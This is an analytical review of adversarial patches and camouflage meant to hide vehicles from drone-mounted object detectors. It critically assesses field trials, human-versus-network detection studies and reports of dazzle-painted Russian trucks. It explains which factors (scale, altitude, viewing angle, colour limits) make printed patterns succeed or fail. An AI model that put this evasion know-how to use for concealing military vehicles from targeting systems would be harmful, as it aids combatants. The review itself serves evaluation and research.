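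The detector misses the second car in half the frames whether the threshold is 0.4 or 0.5. It finds the first car in every frame at 0.4 and in none at 0.5. The same ratio can therefore correspond to a miss rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. The difference matters to a drone crew, who would probably notice a box flickering around the second car but might never see one around the first.

Whether the detector misses a car also depends on the car's starting score, as it did for the four trucks in the first section. With a ratio of 0.75, like that of the white car in the car park, and a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss a car that started at 0.6 but not one that started at 0.9.

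A second measure, the normalised detection rate, is closer to what a crew needs to know. It is the share of frames in which the detector finds the car with the patch, divided by the share in which it finds the car without the patch. If the detector finds a car in 90% of frames without a patch and 45% with one, the rate is 0.5. Du and colleagues plot this rate for every threshold, and the curves differ clearly from car to car.

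### A failed test in the Mojave Desert

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, got the opposite result. They had a Jeep filmed from a drone in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 ft (about 120 m). They fixed patches 1.2 m square to the roof, laid others along the route and ran four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN on the footage. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

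Unlike the patches of Du and colleagues, these were meant to produce many false detections inside the patch and to suppress the detection of nearby objects. In simulation, the larger patch cut one detector's average precision from 71% to 2%, but the detector's average recall, which reflects how many of the vehicles it finds, fell only from 77% to 73%. The detector still found almost as many vehicles as before, along with many false alarms, so a steep fall in average precision does not prove that a pattern hides anything.

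Two checks help narrow down why the printed patches failed. Close-up phone photographs of the prints caused false detections, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Digital copies pasted into the desert footage also worked, so the unfamiliar background did not cause the failure either.

Scale is the most likely explanation. One patch was 160 pixels wide and came from satellite images with a ground sample distance of 30 cm, so it covered 48 m of ground in those images. The print was 1.2 m wide, one fortieth of that. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size was enough to remove its effect. Randomly varying a pattern's size and angle during training makes it more tolerant of such changes, but the team did this for only one patch. That patch, trained at sizes from half to double, did no better, but a factor of 40 is far outside that range.

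The detectors were also weak. The one trained on satellite images had an average precision of 5% on its own test images, compared with about 22% for the basic model the dataset's publishers had released. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge these limits, yet conclude that adversarial patches do not seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical AI systems. Their trial supports the narrower conclusion that a patch computed at one scale fails at a very different one.

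### One outdoor trial in two papers

The outdoor results in Woo and Lee and in Du and colleagues should count as one successful trial. Woo and Lee describe a YOLOv3 detector, cameras at about 40 m and 60 m, and grey, white and blue cars, but their table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues and matches the earlier figures in every entry. The frame totals are also the same, at 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park. In a shorter Korean paper, *Evaluating Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detectors in Satellite Aerial Imegery*, Woo and Lee describe their work as a reproduction of one of the first physical attacks on an aerial car detector.

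The optimised strips worked better than the roof patch in simulation but worse when printed and tested outdoors. In simulation, the strips cut a car's detection score to 14% of its original value on average, and the roof patch cut it to 27%. Outdoors, with the two cars parked in the sun in the same street, the roof patch cut their scores to 25% and 29%, close to the simulated figure, while the strips cut them to 43% and 75%. The 75% is not much better than the 79% that random strips left in simulation.

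Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays in the same position on the car, whereas small placement errors and changes of viewpoint alter where the strips appear relative to the car. This is plausible, because a program can place simulated strips in exactly the positions used in the optimisation. The strips are also only 20 cm wide, so a drone's camera records few pixels across them.

Even in simulation, the ranking of the patterns depends on the measure. The strips lowered the detector's confidence most, but the roof patch reduced average precision slightly more (see the table in the previous section). A random pattern on the roof had 72% of the optimised patch's effect on average precision, but only 40% of its effect on the average score. Reports that give only one of these measures can make the optimised pattern look much more or less important than it is.

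### A car wrapped from bonnet to boot

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested full-coverage camouflage on a Peugeot 307 saloon. They describe this as the first such test on a real vehicle with measured results. An earlier project had computed the pattern on YOLOv3 for a different car. To adapt it, the team matched the bonnets, doors, roofs and boots of the two cars, scaled each part separately and blended the seams. The design files were the right size for a 1:24 model, so the team enlarged them with a neural network that fills in missing detail. They then printed the pattern on matt film, which produces less glare than glossy film.

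The team took 394 photographs in daylight, some before and some after wrapping the car. They photographed it while walking around it at two distances, and from a rooftop about two storeys up. The team then ran six detectors on the images at a threshold of 0.25.

| Detector | Miss rate, unwrapped (%) | Miss rate, wrapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| YOLO11 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
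| RT-DETR | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| SSD | 14.1 | 12.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6 | 10.4 |

YOLOv5 missed the car about four times as often after it was wrapped, but still found it in 83% of cases. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car less often than the unwrapped one. The pattern is unlikely to have helped them. The wrapped car was photographed about a week later, and differences in light and camera position may have made it easier to detect.

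The same differences could have raised or lowered the other figures. If about half of the photographs show the wrapped car, YOLO11's increase corresponds to about six photographs, which chance could easily produce. YOLOv5's corresponds to about 26, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the team did not wrap the car in an ordinary pattern for comparison, so the trial cannot show how much of YOLOv5's loss came from optimising the pattern and how much from the car looking unusual.

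The paper also gives results from simulation and a scale model. Each cell in the next table shows the miss rate without the pattern, then with it.

| Setting | YOLOv5 (%) | YOLOv8 (%) | RT-DETR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.8 → 59.5 | 29.2 → 63.2 | 13.1 → 63.3 |
| Scale model | 31.6 → 19.8 | 39.7 → 47.3 | 32.8 → 62.8 |
| Real car | 3.9 → 17.0 | 4.7 → 10.5 | 0.0 → 2.5 |

Di and colleagues describe the pattern gradually losing its effect from simulation to scale model to real car. The YOLOv8 results fit that description, and the RT-DETR results roughly fit it. But YOLOv5 missed the scale model less often with the pattern than without it, so its scale-model result does not fit.

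The miss rates without a pattern also differ widely. In simulation, YOLOv5 already missed 29% of cars, which suggests that those images were much harder than the photographs of the Peugeot. It is fairer to count only the cars that a detector would have found without the pattern, and the gap between simulation and the real car remains large on this measure. For YOLOv5, the pattern hid about 43% of these cars in simulation, (59.5 − 28.8) ÷ (100 − 28.8), and about 14% in the photographs. For RT-DETR, it hid 58% in simulation and 2.5% in the photographs.

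Part of such a gap can arise before printing. When Suryanto and colleagues moved the FCA pattern from a simple renderer to a more realistic one, it lost most of its effect.

The team took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and dusk. YOLOv5's miss rate was 7.6%, less than half its daytime rate, and SSD missed none. Di and colleagues conclude that weak light hides the fine detail of the pattern. But SSD had missed the unwrapped car in 14.1% of the daytime photographs, so the evening photographs must have been easier for some other reason. Without evening photographs of the unwrapped car, the effect of the light remains unknown.

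### The 26 drone photographs

The aerial test is the part of the Peugeot trial most relevant to drones, but also the weakest. The team photographed the wrapped car from above with a small DJI drone and ran several detectors on the 26 images. In the examples they show, YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN a bottle, and two other detectors a cell phone. Di and colleagues conclude that the pattern is especially effective from above, where the camera captures mostly the patterned roof and few wheels or lights.

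The paper gives no miss rate for these images and no results for the unwrapped car from the same viewpoint. The detectors were trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, with no further training on aerial views. From directly above, an unwrapped car looks like a rounded rectangle with a dark panel at each end, and these detectors might well label it a cell phone too.

Hartnett and colleagues tested four detectors, and the one trained only on COCO had an average precision of 0% on aerial images of ordinary cars. Those images were much coarser than photographs from a low drone, so the result does not show whether the detectors would have recognized the Peugeot without its wrap. It does show that a wrong label from above is weak evidence that an attack worked. It would be useful to repeat the test with a detector trained on aerial images, photographing the car from the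 same positions before and after wrapping.

### Printable decals and their controls

Unlike the trials on real cars, the main comparison by Shrestha and colleagues includes a control the same size as the patch for every attack rate. The control was a plain cargo marking, 2 m square, that was also the starting design for the patch.

The table shows the simulated attack success rates for four detectors, all trained on aerial views from the same simulator. It includes both the patch in the printer's measured colours and the one in a generic palette.

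| Detector | Plain cargo marking (%) | Patch, printer's colours (%) | Patch, generic colours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| FCOS | 4.9 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7 | 4.1 | 6.3 |

Of every 1,000 vehicles that the FCOS detector had found, it lost 53 with the printable patch and 49 with the cargo marking used as a control, so the optimised pattern accounted for only about four of the losses. Across the table, the control caused between a third and nine-tenths as many losses as the patch.

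Many of the successes may also be narrow. In the RetinaNet examples the study shows, the vehicle's score fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, RetinaNet would still detect those vehicles.

The estimated effect of an optimised pattern depends on the control. Against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, the printable patch succeeded in 12.7% of cases, a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2%, and the cargo marking in 0.1%. The pattern's estimated contribution is therefore 12.6 percentage points when compared with the cargo marking, but 4.5 when compared with the square. The cargo marking may have been a weak control because it looks like something a truck would carry, while a grey square merges with the road. A trial with several controls would give a range instead of a single figure that may overstate the effect.

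The patch also acted mainly on the area it covered. On SegFormer-B0, it removed the vehicle label from 11.1% of the vehicle's pixels under the decal and 1.9% of those outside it. On one vehicle, a truck with a large, featureless box body, decals made the roof easier to outline. The model outlined the bare roof poorly, and adding a grey square improved the outline in 96% of cases. The adversarial patch also improved it, though by less than the cargo marking. If a network already recognises a vehicle poorly, adding anything to the roof could make the vehicle easier to recognise.

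### No successes in 21 photographs

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal and stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles. A small model can stand in for a real vehicle because the number of pixels it fills depends only on the ratio of its size to its distance from the camera. A one-twentieth-scale model photographed from 1.5 m fills as many pixels as the full-size vehicle would from 30 m. But paint gloss, haze and drone movement differ between a tabletop and the open air.

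The team took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a model with and without the decal from the same position. They had planned to use a printed frame of markers to calculate the camera's distance, but they assembled it incorrectly, so they used the known length of each model instead. In 21 of the pairs, the equivalent altitude fell within the simulated range of 19 to 63 m. RetinaNet detected the vehicle in all 21, both with and without the decal.

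Zero successes in 21 attempts do not prove that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no success is (1 − p)²¹. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²¹ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

The printed decal succeeded in none of 21 attempts, so with 95% confidence its success rate is at most 13.3%. This is compatible with the 12.1% rate that the researchers simulated for views from almost directly above. At that rate, 21 attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. At 5.1%, the simulated rate for RetinaNet over all viewing angles, they would all fail about a third of the time. The photographs therefore cannot show whether the decal was less effective on the tabletop than in simulation.

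Even the 13.3% bound is probably too low, because the attempts were not independent. The 21 pairs came from seven camera positions, and two photographs from the same position are likely to give the same result. Counting each position once gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or 35%.

The decal did succeed in one pair, which the team excluded because its equivalent altitude was below the simulated range. The vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. The exclusion is reasonable because the bound applies only to the simulated altitudes, but the result suggests that the decal may work at very short range.

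Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the trial. The decal was on a pickup's cargo bed instead of a roof, the camera looked almost straight down, and there were only two models. They estimate that distinguishing a 12.1% success rate from zero would take around 100 pairs. They also cite Hartnett and colleagues and Woo and Lee as two independent studies suggesting that patterns lose effect outside simulation. But the outdoor figures in Woo and Lee's paper come from Du and colleagues, whose roof patches worked about as well in the street as in simulation.

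### What weakens a printed pattern

Altitude has the largest effect of any single factor, although the best evidence for this comes from simulation. The success rate of Shrestha and colleagues' patch against SegFormer-B0 fell from 69% at 19–30 m to 18.2% at 30–40 m, 6.7% at 40–50 m and 3.6% at 50–63 m. Most of the loss had therefore occurred by 40 m, the altitude for which the team had designed the patch.

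These altitudes apply only to the simulated camera, which had a wide-angle lens. It recorded the 2 m patch as about 57 pixels across from 25 m, and about 25 pixels across from 56 m. The camera in the earlier worked example has a longer lens and would record the patch as 57 pixels across from about 73 m. A reconnaissance drone that zooms in on a suspicious shape could make the pattern more effective again, but would also give its operator a better view of the vehicle.

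The results on real cars are consistent with this but do not prove it. The roof patch reduced the grey car's score to 25% of its unpatched value at 40 m and to 51% at 60 m. For the white car, the figures were 29% and 75%. However, the camera, the surroundings and the patch also differed between the two sites.

Viewing angle matters nearly as much for a flat patch. A roof decal seen from 60° off the vertical appears half as long as it does from above, and the vehicle's unpatterned side comes into view. In the simulation, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 had already dropped from 29% to 7.4% at 30–40° from the vertical. Full-coverage camouflage should be less affected, but Di and colleagues do not report miss rates by angle.

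Printing weakens adversarial patterns less than one might expect. Restricting the patch to the printer's colours changed its success by at most about 13 percentage points on any network that Shrestha and colleagues tested. The restriction made the patch more effective against the segmentation model DeepLabv3-R101 but less effective against CLIPSeg, a model that finds objects from a text description. Against the detectors, the patch lost at most 2.2 points, though that was most of its small effect on YOLOv8n. Du and colleagues' posters on coated paper also remained effective from 40 m.

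Applying all the restrictions at once lowers the success rate more. A smaller patch, 1.2 m square, succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 4.2% of cases when the program could choose any colours and shapes, but in only 0.1% when it had to limit detail and colour and make the patch resemble the cargo marking. These restrictions left the program only 378 values to adjust.

Ordinary changes in daylight seem to matter little. In the street, the roof patch left 25% of the grey car's score in the sun and 26% in the shade. On the white car, it worked somewhat better in the shade. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the success rate was 17.4% in the morning, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening. Neither study tested a real vehicle at night or in rain or snow.

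The effect of the vehicle's shape is harder to assess. Di and colleagues stretched and cropped a pattern to fit a car it had not been computed for, and they name this as one cause of its poor performance. But they also changed the scale, material and surroundings, so the effect of shape cannot be isolated. Results do differ widely between vehicles. In the same car park, in the sun, the roof patch reduced the grey car's score by half and the white car's by a quarter.

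The effect of the detector is easier to isolate, because several detectors can process the same photographs. On the wrapped Peugeot, the miss rate rose by 13.1 percentage points for YOLOv5, 5.8 for YOLOv8 and 3.0 for YOLO11. Newer versions may be more robust, or they may have less in common with YOLOv3, which was used to compute the pattern. The simulation did not show this trend. In it, the miss rate rose by 31 points for YOLOv5, 34 for YOLOv8 and 50 for RT-DETR. On the real car, this order was reversed, and the pattern barely affected RT-DETR.

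## How people and detectors differ on the same camouflage

Ordinary camouflage hampers both people and learned detectors, and they tend to struggle with the same targets. They differ most when a bold pattern breaks up a shape at close range, and when the pattern was optimized to fool a neural network. This evidence comes from tests with camouflaged people and edited images. No published test appears to have had people and detectors search for the same netted vehicles.

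How many vehicles escape depends on whether the operator and the detector miss the same ones. If each would miss 30 of 100 vehicles and both search every frame, 30 escape when their misses are identical, but only about 9 when their misses are unrelated. But if the operator sees only what the detector reports, unrelated misses raise the number that escape from 30 to 51, because the detector misses 30 and the operator overlooks 21 of the other 70.

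### Six observers and one small network

*A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested whether a detector's confidence could stand in for human observers. The researchers pasted a man, always in the same frontal pose, into two scenes, one of bush and desert and one urban. His suit used colours sampled from one of the scenes, either averaged into a single colour or arranged in a fractal pattern with blotches of many sizes. The researchers then ran YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast network, on each picture to detect a person.

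Six people, two of them authors and none with a military background, looked at 64 of the pictures four times each. They pressed a key when they spotted the man, which gave the search time. Next they looked far to one side of him and moved their gaze closer until they could just recognise a person. The angle left between their gaze and the man is the identification conspicuity. It is smaller for a well-camouflaged man, who is recognisable only close to the centre of gaze.

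The same people also viewed 14 frames from a film of a man in Dutch woodland camouflage walking through a forest. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures rank the images in the same order, −1 if in opposite orders, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Pasted figures | Film frames |
|---|---|---|
| Network confidence and search time | −0.65 | −0.30 |
| Network confidence and conspicuity | 0.76 | 0.58 |
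| Search time and conspicuity | −0.84 | −0.05 |

For the pasted figures, when the network was less confident, people took longer to find the man and had to direct their gaze closer to him to recognise him. In the film, only the correlation between confidence and conspicuity was statistically significant. The man was so easy to find that average search times varied little, all falling between 0.5 and 0.75 seconds. With 14 frames, the correlation of −0.30 between confidence and search time is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.3, so the film neither confirms nor contradicts the stronger correlation found for the pasted figures.

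Part of the agreement between people and networks may be due to the pasted man's size rather than his camouflage, because he shrank with distance and small figures are harder for both to detect. The study does not report correlations for figures of equal size.

The effect of changing the suit is more informative. In the next table, lower values mean better camouflage.

| Change to the suit | Network's mean confidence | Conspicuity, bush and desert | Conspicuity, urban |
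|---|---|---|---|
| From the other scene's colours to matching ones | 0.77 → 0.63 | 6.4° → 5.3° | 7.6° → 6.5° |
| From one flat colour to a fractal pattern | 0.85 → 0.55 | 6.3° → 5.4° | 7.3° → 6.8° |

Matching colours and the pattern each helped against both people and the network, though one of these differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The pattern affected the network about twice as much as the colours did, while for people the colours mattered slightly more. Search times also suggest that colours mattered more to people. In the bush and desert scene, they took 0.88 seconds to find a man in matching colours and 0.67 seconds otherwise, while the pattern made no significant difference. The comparison between people and the network is rough because the network's averages cover many more positions than people saw and include suits without shading.

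One suit, with the fractal pattern in high-contrast bush and desert colours, accounts for much of the disagreement. A detector's confidence normally falls with distance, but in the urban scene it rose for this suit. The researchers suggest that up close the dark blotches appeared to remove an arm or another body part, and that the detector needed most of the body to be visible. People can recognise a person from a fragment. From farther away the blotches merged, and the detector performed similarly on the patterned and plain suits. In the film, it also missed the man when he squatted.

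A team that used this network to choose a camouflage pattern could therefore overrate bold, shape-breaking designs. The finding may not apply to vehicles, which have no limbs and rarely change shape, or to views from above. YOLOv4-tiny is also old and small, and the researchers recommend repeating the comparison with other networks.

### Detectors and vehicles under nets

The evidence on vehicles covers only detectors. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncovered military vehicle and tested it on photographs from the web, including 93 of vehicles under foliage, 141 under netting and 69 with multispectral coverings.

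They also trained versions on data in which a quarter of the images showed artificial camouflage. Some had black bars across them, and in others an image-editing model had added foliage, nets or coverings to uncovered vehicles. The table gives average precision, averaged over vehicle types, under the stricter rule for box overlap.

| Training images | Uncovered (%) | Foliage (%) | Netting (%) | Multispectral covering (%) |
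|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered vehicles only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With edited camouflage | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With edited camouflage, editor tuned on real examples | 86.1 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

Netting lowered the first detector's score by 26 percentage points, and foliage lowered it by 33. The photographs are mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle is easy to see, and the difficulty is telling similar types apart. If the detector draws a good box around a netted Leopard 2 but labels it an M1A2, the test counts that as an error, although a drone crew would still have a box around a tank. The drops therefore don't mean that the detector overlooked a quarter or a third of the vehicles.

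The multispectral coverings lowered the score by only 11 points. According to Stein and colleagues, the coverings change the surface texture but leave the vehicle's outline largely intact, while nets and branches break it up. The photographs of coverings include only four vehicle types, compared with seven for the uncovered vehicles, so the figures are not strictly comparable. They also don't measure how well the coverings work against thermal or radar sensors, where they should help most.

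Training the detector on images edited to add camouflage recovered 14 of the 26 points lost to netting, even though the training set contained no real camouflaged vehicles. Training with black bars over the vehicles recovered 8 points, so more than half of the gain could have come from training on partly hidden vehicles. Realism mattered more for foliage, where edited images gained 20 points and black bars gained 4.5.

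The editor was worse at imitating multispectral coverings, and training on its images lowered the detector's precision on them. Tuning the editor on 14 real examples restored precision to about its original level. When its images made up half of the training set, precision rose to 79.8% on these coverings but fell from 67.5% to 64.9% on all camouflage.

Any protection that netted vehicles get from being unfamiliar to detectors will probably shrink. Nets are common in war footage, so an opponent can collect real training examples instead of making artificial ones. Researchers are also building detectors specifically for such targets. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MilDetr*, justify their detector by noting that existing methods often fail when a target's appearance and contours are confusing.

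A drone dataset shows that training detectors on camouflaged vehicles does not solve the problem when the vehicles are small. For *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,726 image sets of camouflaged tanks, missile vehicles and jeeps. Each vehicle fills at most 0.03% of the 2,448 × 2,048-pixel polarization image, the area of a square less than 40 pixels wide. The researchers trained a separate YOLOv5 detector for each camera on four-fifths of the sets and tested it on the rest.

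The detector for polarized visible light missed 38% of the vehicles, the near-infrared one 41% and the thermal one 48%. About nine in ten of their detections were correct. Some of the misses may be vehicles that were found but put in the wrong category, since the five categories include metal and plastic versions of the same vehicle. A detector that mistakes a plastic tank for a metal one still marks its location.

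The dataset has no uncovered vehicles for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the miss rate is due to camouflage. Small size alone could explain much of it. In one example the thermal detector missed a metal tank, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the low emissivity of metal. Their explanation fits bare metal or a metallised covering better than ordinary paint, since the painted cars in the infrared sticker experiment had a high emissivity of about 0.8.

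### The cost of blending in

Adversarial patterns often rely on strong contrasts, while blending in requires removing contrast. Designers who want both therefore add a penalty for standing out:

total = detection score + λ × mismatch with the surroundings

The weight λ sets how much appearance counts, and the program looks for the pattern with the lowest total. Here is an invented choice between three patterns:

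| Pattern | Detection score | Mismatch | Total, λ = 0.2 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garish | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| Muted | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Background colours | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

As λ rises from 0.2 to 2, the program first selects the garish pattern, then the muted one, and then the one in background colours. At a detection threshold of 0.4, this last pattern no longer hides the vehicle from the detector.

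Adhikari and colleagues proposed their patches to hide aircraft from automatic detection, not from manual inspection. In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) aimed at both and measured how different penalties for appearance affected the results. Their method starts from a pattern that resembles an urban scene and alters it to draw a vision network's attention away from the vehicle. Without any penalty for appearance, the pattern reduced YOLOv8's average precision to 12% in simulation, and GPT-4o, a language model that can assess images, rated its naturalness 3.8. At the penalty weights the researchers chose, average precision was 22% and the rating was 5.9. A much heavier penalty for departing from the background pattern raised average precision to 44% without improving the rating, which was 5.6.

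The two aims also overlap, because a vehicle that matches its surroundings gives a network less contrast. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, make it possible to separate the two effects. They trained an image generator to repaint cars in aerial photographs with a ground sample distance of 12.5 cm, taking the new style either from the car's immediate surroundings or from something typical of the scene, such as trees for a car park. The generator learned only to blend the car in during the first stage of training, and also to lower the detector's score during the second.

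| Detector and source of the style | Original car, average precision (%) | Blended in (%) | Blended in and adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, surroundings | 98.3 | 92.4 | 18.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, typical object | 98.3 | 77.2 | 27.5 |
| ViTDet, surroundings | 97.8 | 85.2 | 13.7 |
| ViTDet, typical object | 97.8 | 52.9 | 11.1 |

The middle column is a size-matched control, since it shows the effect of an ordinary repaint of the same area. Blending in lowered the detectors' scores by 6 to 45 points, and the adversarial stage lowered them by a further 42 to 74. Copying the immediate surroundings had the smaller effect on both networks, although one would expect it to hide a car best from a person. A car in the style of a tree may have been more unusual for the networks than one in the colour of the road.

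These results come from edited images, and the generator makes a new design for each photograph. A crew would need one design that works from every direction. But patterns made against Faster R-CNN also worked against three other detectors, cutting their average precision from at least 95% to between 19% and 34%. When asked whether a vehicle was present, multimodal language models were right 96% of the time with the original images and 11% with the altered ones.

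*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to clothing designed for drone views, penalising colours far from a military palette and patterns with too much or too little local contrast. In simulation, a pattern computed on Faster R-CNN made that detector miss the wearer in 93% of cases, and seven other detectors missed between 40% and 96%. A pattern computed on YOLOv8 was less effective, with miss rates of 67% on YOLOv8 and 14% to 79% on the others.

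The penalty raised a measure of colour similarity to the environment from 64% to 75%. Yan and colleagues give no miss rate for the pattern without the penalty, so it is unknown whether the better colour match made the pattern less effective against the detector.

### From edited images to objects

Few tests use physical objects, and their results are mixed. Xie and colleagues printed patterns on paper, stuck them on a toy truck and photographed it on asphalt. YOLOv8's score for the truck rose from 0.74 without a pattern to 0.84 with the UYE pattern, so the pattern made detection easier. The score from Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in text, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. GPT-4o's naturalness rating rose from 4.9 to 6.1.

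Fang and colleagues projected their designs onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. All 15 designs evaded Faster R-CNN, but the detection thresholds were very high, at 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the ground-level ones. Aerial designs based on the surroundings kept the score below 0.22, low enough to evade detection at most practical thresholds. Scores reached 0.55 for aerial designs based on a typical object and 0.71 for some ground-level designs, so a threshold of 0.4 might still have led to some of those vehicles being detected. Projecting the designs also avoided the problems of ink, gloss and daylight.

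To test VFACamou, researchers used a drone to film a person in a printed shirt and trousers from changing distances and angles. They report that the pattern remained effective against several detectors, but their success rate counts every frame in which a detector misses the person, including any it would have missed with ordinary clothes. They also trained the pattern only for cameras 2° to 18° above the horizontal, which suits a drone approaching low or watching from a distance, but not one hovering overhead.

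### Looking natural and being hard to find

Studies of patterns meant to fool both people and networks have mostly measured how natural the vehicle looks. Viewers judge this after they have found the vehicle, so it doesn't measure concealment, which is whether they find it at all. A white delivery van on a green field, for example, looks natural, but anyone can spot it at once.

Fang and colleagues asked participants which of three repainted vehicles best matched the style of a reference area. When the reference was the surroundings, participants chose the new method 53% of the time, compared with 37% for Diff-PGD and 10% for AdvCAM, two earlier methods. When the reference was a typical object, they chose it 85% of the time. In the aerial images with the surroundings as reference, participants rated the new method about the same as Diff-PGD, even though it was the stronger attack, reducing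 Faster R-CNN's average precision to 18%, compared with 73% for Diff-PGD.

The questionnaire could not measure concealment because it marked the vehicle's position with a box. Participants also could not choose the original car. In a second survey, they picked the most natural of three edited vehicles. For aerial images, they chose the full method's vehicle 71% of the time, but the other two vehicles came from weakened versions of the same method.

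The method may even work against concealment. Its training penalises changes to the car's brightness in order to preserve the vehicle's structure. A white car on dark asphalt will tend to stay light whatever its new hue, so a person can find it by that contrast alone.

Xie and colleagues openly state a different aim. They cite cars decorated with anime characters, which attract attention but strike people as art rather than an attempt to hide. Volunteers rated the naturalness of several patterns in simulated street scenes, apparently on a scale from 0 to 10. In the table, UPC and DAC are older designs that also considered appearance, and FCA is the full-coverage pattern described earlier. The last column comes from DeepGaze, a model that predicts where people will look. Higher values mean more predicted attention on the vehicle.

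| Pattern | Faster R-CNN, average precision (%) | YOLOv8, average precision (%) | Naturalness, rated by people | Predicted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 55.6 | – | 0.244 |
| Scene colours only | 24.7 | 45.2 | – | 0.272 |
| FCA | 15.1 | 21.2 | 3.7 | 0.393 |
| UPC | 37.0 | 38.2 | 5.8 | 0.336 |
| DAC | 23.5 | 28.0 | 6.1 | 0.340 |
| UYE | 13.7 | 21.8 | 6.0 | 0.360 |

UYE fooled these two detectors about as well as FCA did, and people found it far more natural. A pattern can therefore look less suspicious without losing its effect in simulation. But DeepGaze predicts that every pattern would draw more attention than the undecorated vehicle, with UYE drawing almost 50% more. A second model, which predicts how much an object stands out, gave nearly the same value with and without UYE. Neither prediction suggests that people would overlook the vehicle.

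GPT-4o's ratings need more caution than those from volunteers. With carefully designed prompts, its average scores for seven patterns correlated at 0.93 with the human averages. But the researchers optimised UYE against a network trained on GPT-4o's scores, so a high score from GPT-4o is partly a result of that optimisation. GPT-4o also rated the undecorated vehicle less natural than UYE (5.2 versus 5.9), which is odd if the rating measures how ordinary a vehicle looks.

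VFACamou reports no human ratings. Its abstract claims lower human detection rates, but the only evidence on appearance is the colour-similarity score. The claim is plausible, because matching colours made people slower to find the man in the Amsterdam experiment. However, the score does not measure how much slower people would be, or whether the pattern's contrasts would cancel the benefit.

Looking natural is of little use to a tank, because a drone crew searching for military vehicles will still see a decorated tank as a target. Naturalness would help if it made the crew mistake the vehicle for something unimportant, as a net can make a howitzer resemble a pile of supplies. None of these studies asked participants what they thought the object was.

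The drone test of nets suggested earlier could also show how people and detectors compare. Researchers would add vehicles with ordinary repaints and adversarial patterns to the bare and netted ones, then run detectors on the same footage that the observers search. Recording misses and false alarms for each image would show whether people and detectors overlook the same vehicles, which average precision and naturalness ratings cannot show.

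## Unfamiliar paint, retraining and the detection of patterns

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks in bold black-and-white patterns spread on social media. The patterns make a truck easier for people to notice, so they make sense only as a way to confuse software. Any advantage lasts until the other side retrains its detectors. Patterns optimised by computer against a detector are harder to counter by retraining, but researchers have proposed several defences against them.

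### The striped trucks

According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported on a striped KamAZ truck on 30 May. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes photographs of KamAZ and Ural trucks, some with roughly straight stripes and others with leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. None of the reports gives the number of trucks painted this way, and SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era 'Dazzle' Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026) notes that the location of the photographed KamAZ is unknown.

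According to www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), the paint is supposed to counter the optics of the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* gives the drone's reported price as $6,000 and explains that software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone then flies into it without further guidance. Some experts suspect that the Hornet can also choose targets on its own, but a spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

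If the spokesman is right, the paint could help mainly at the flagging stage, since an operator who supervises several drones may never look closely at a truck that the software hasn't flagged. Once the operator has selected a truck, strong contrast probably makes it easier for the software to follow.

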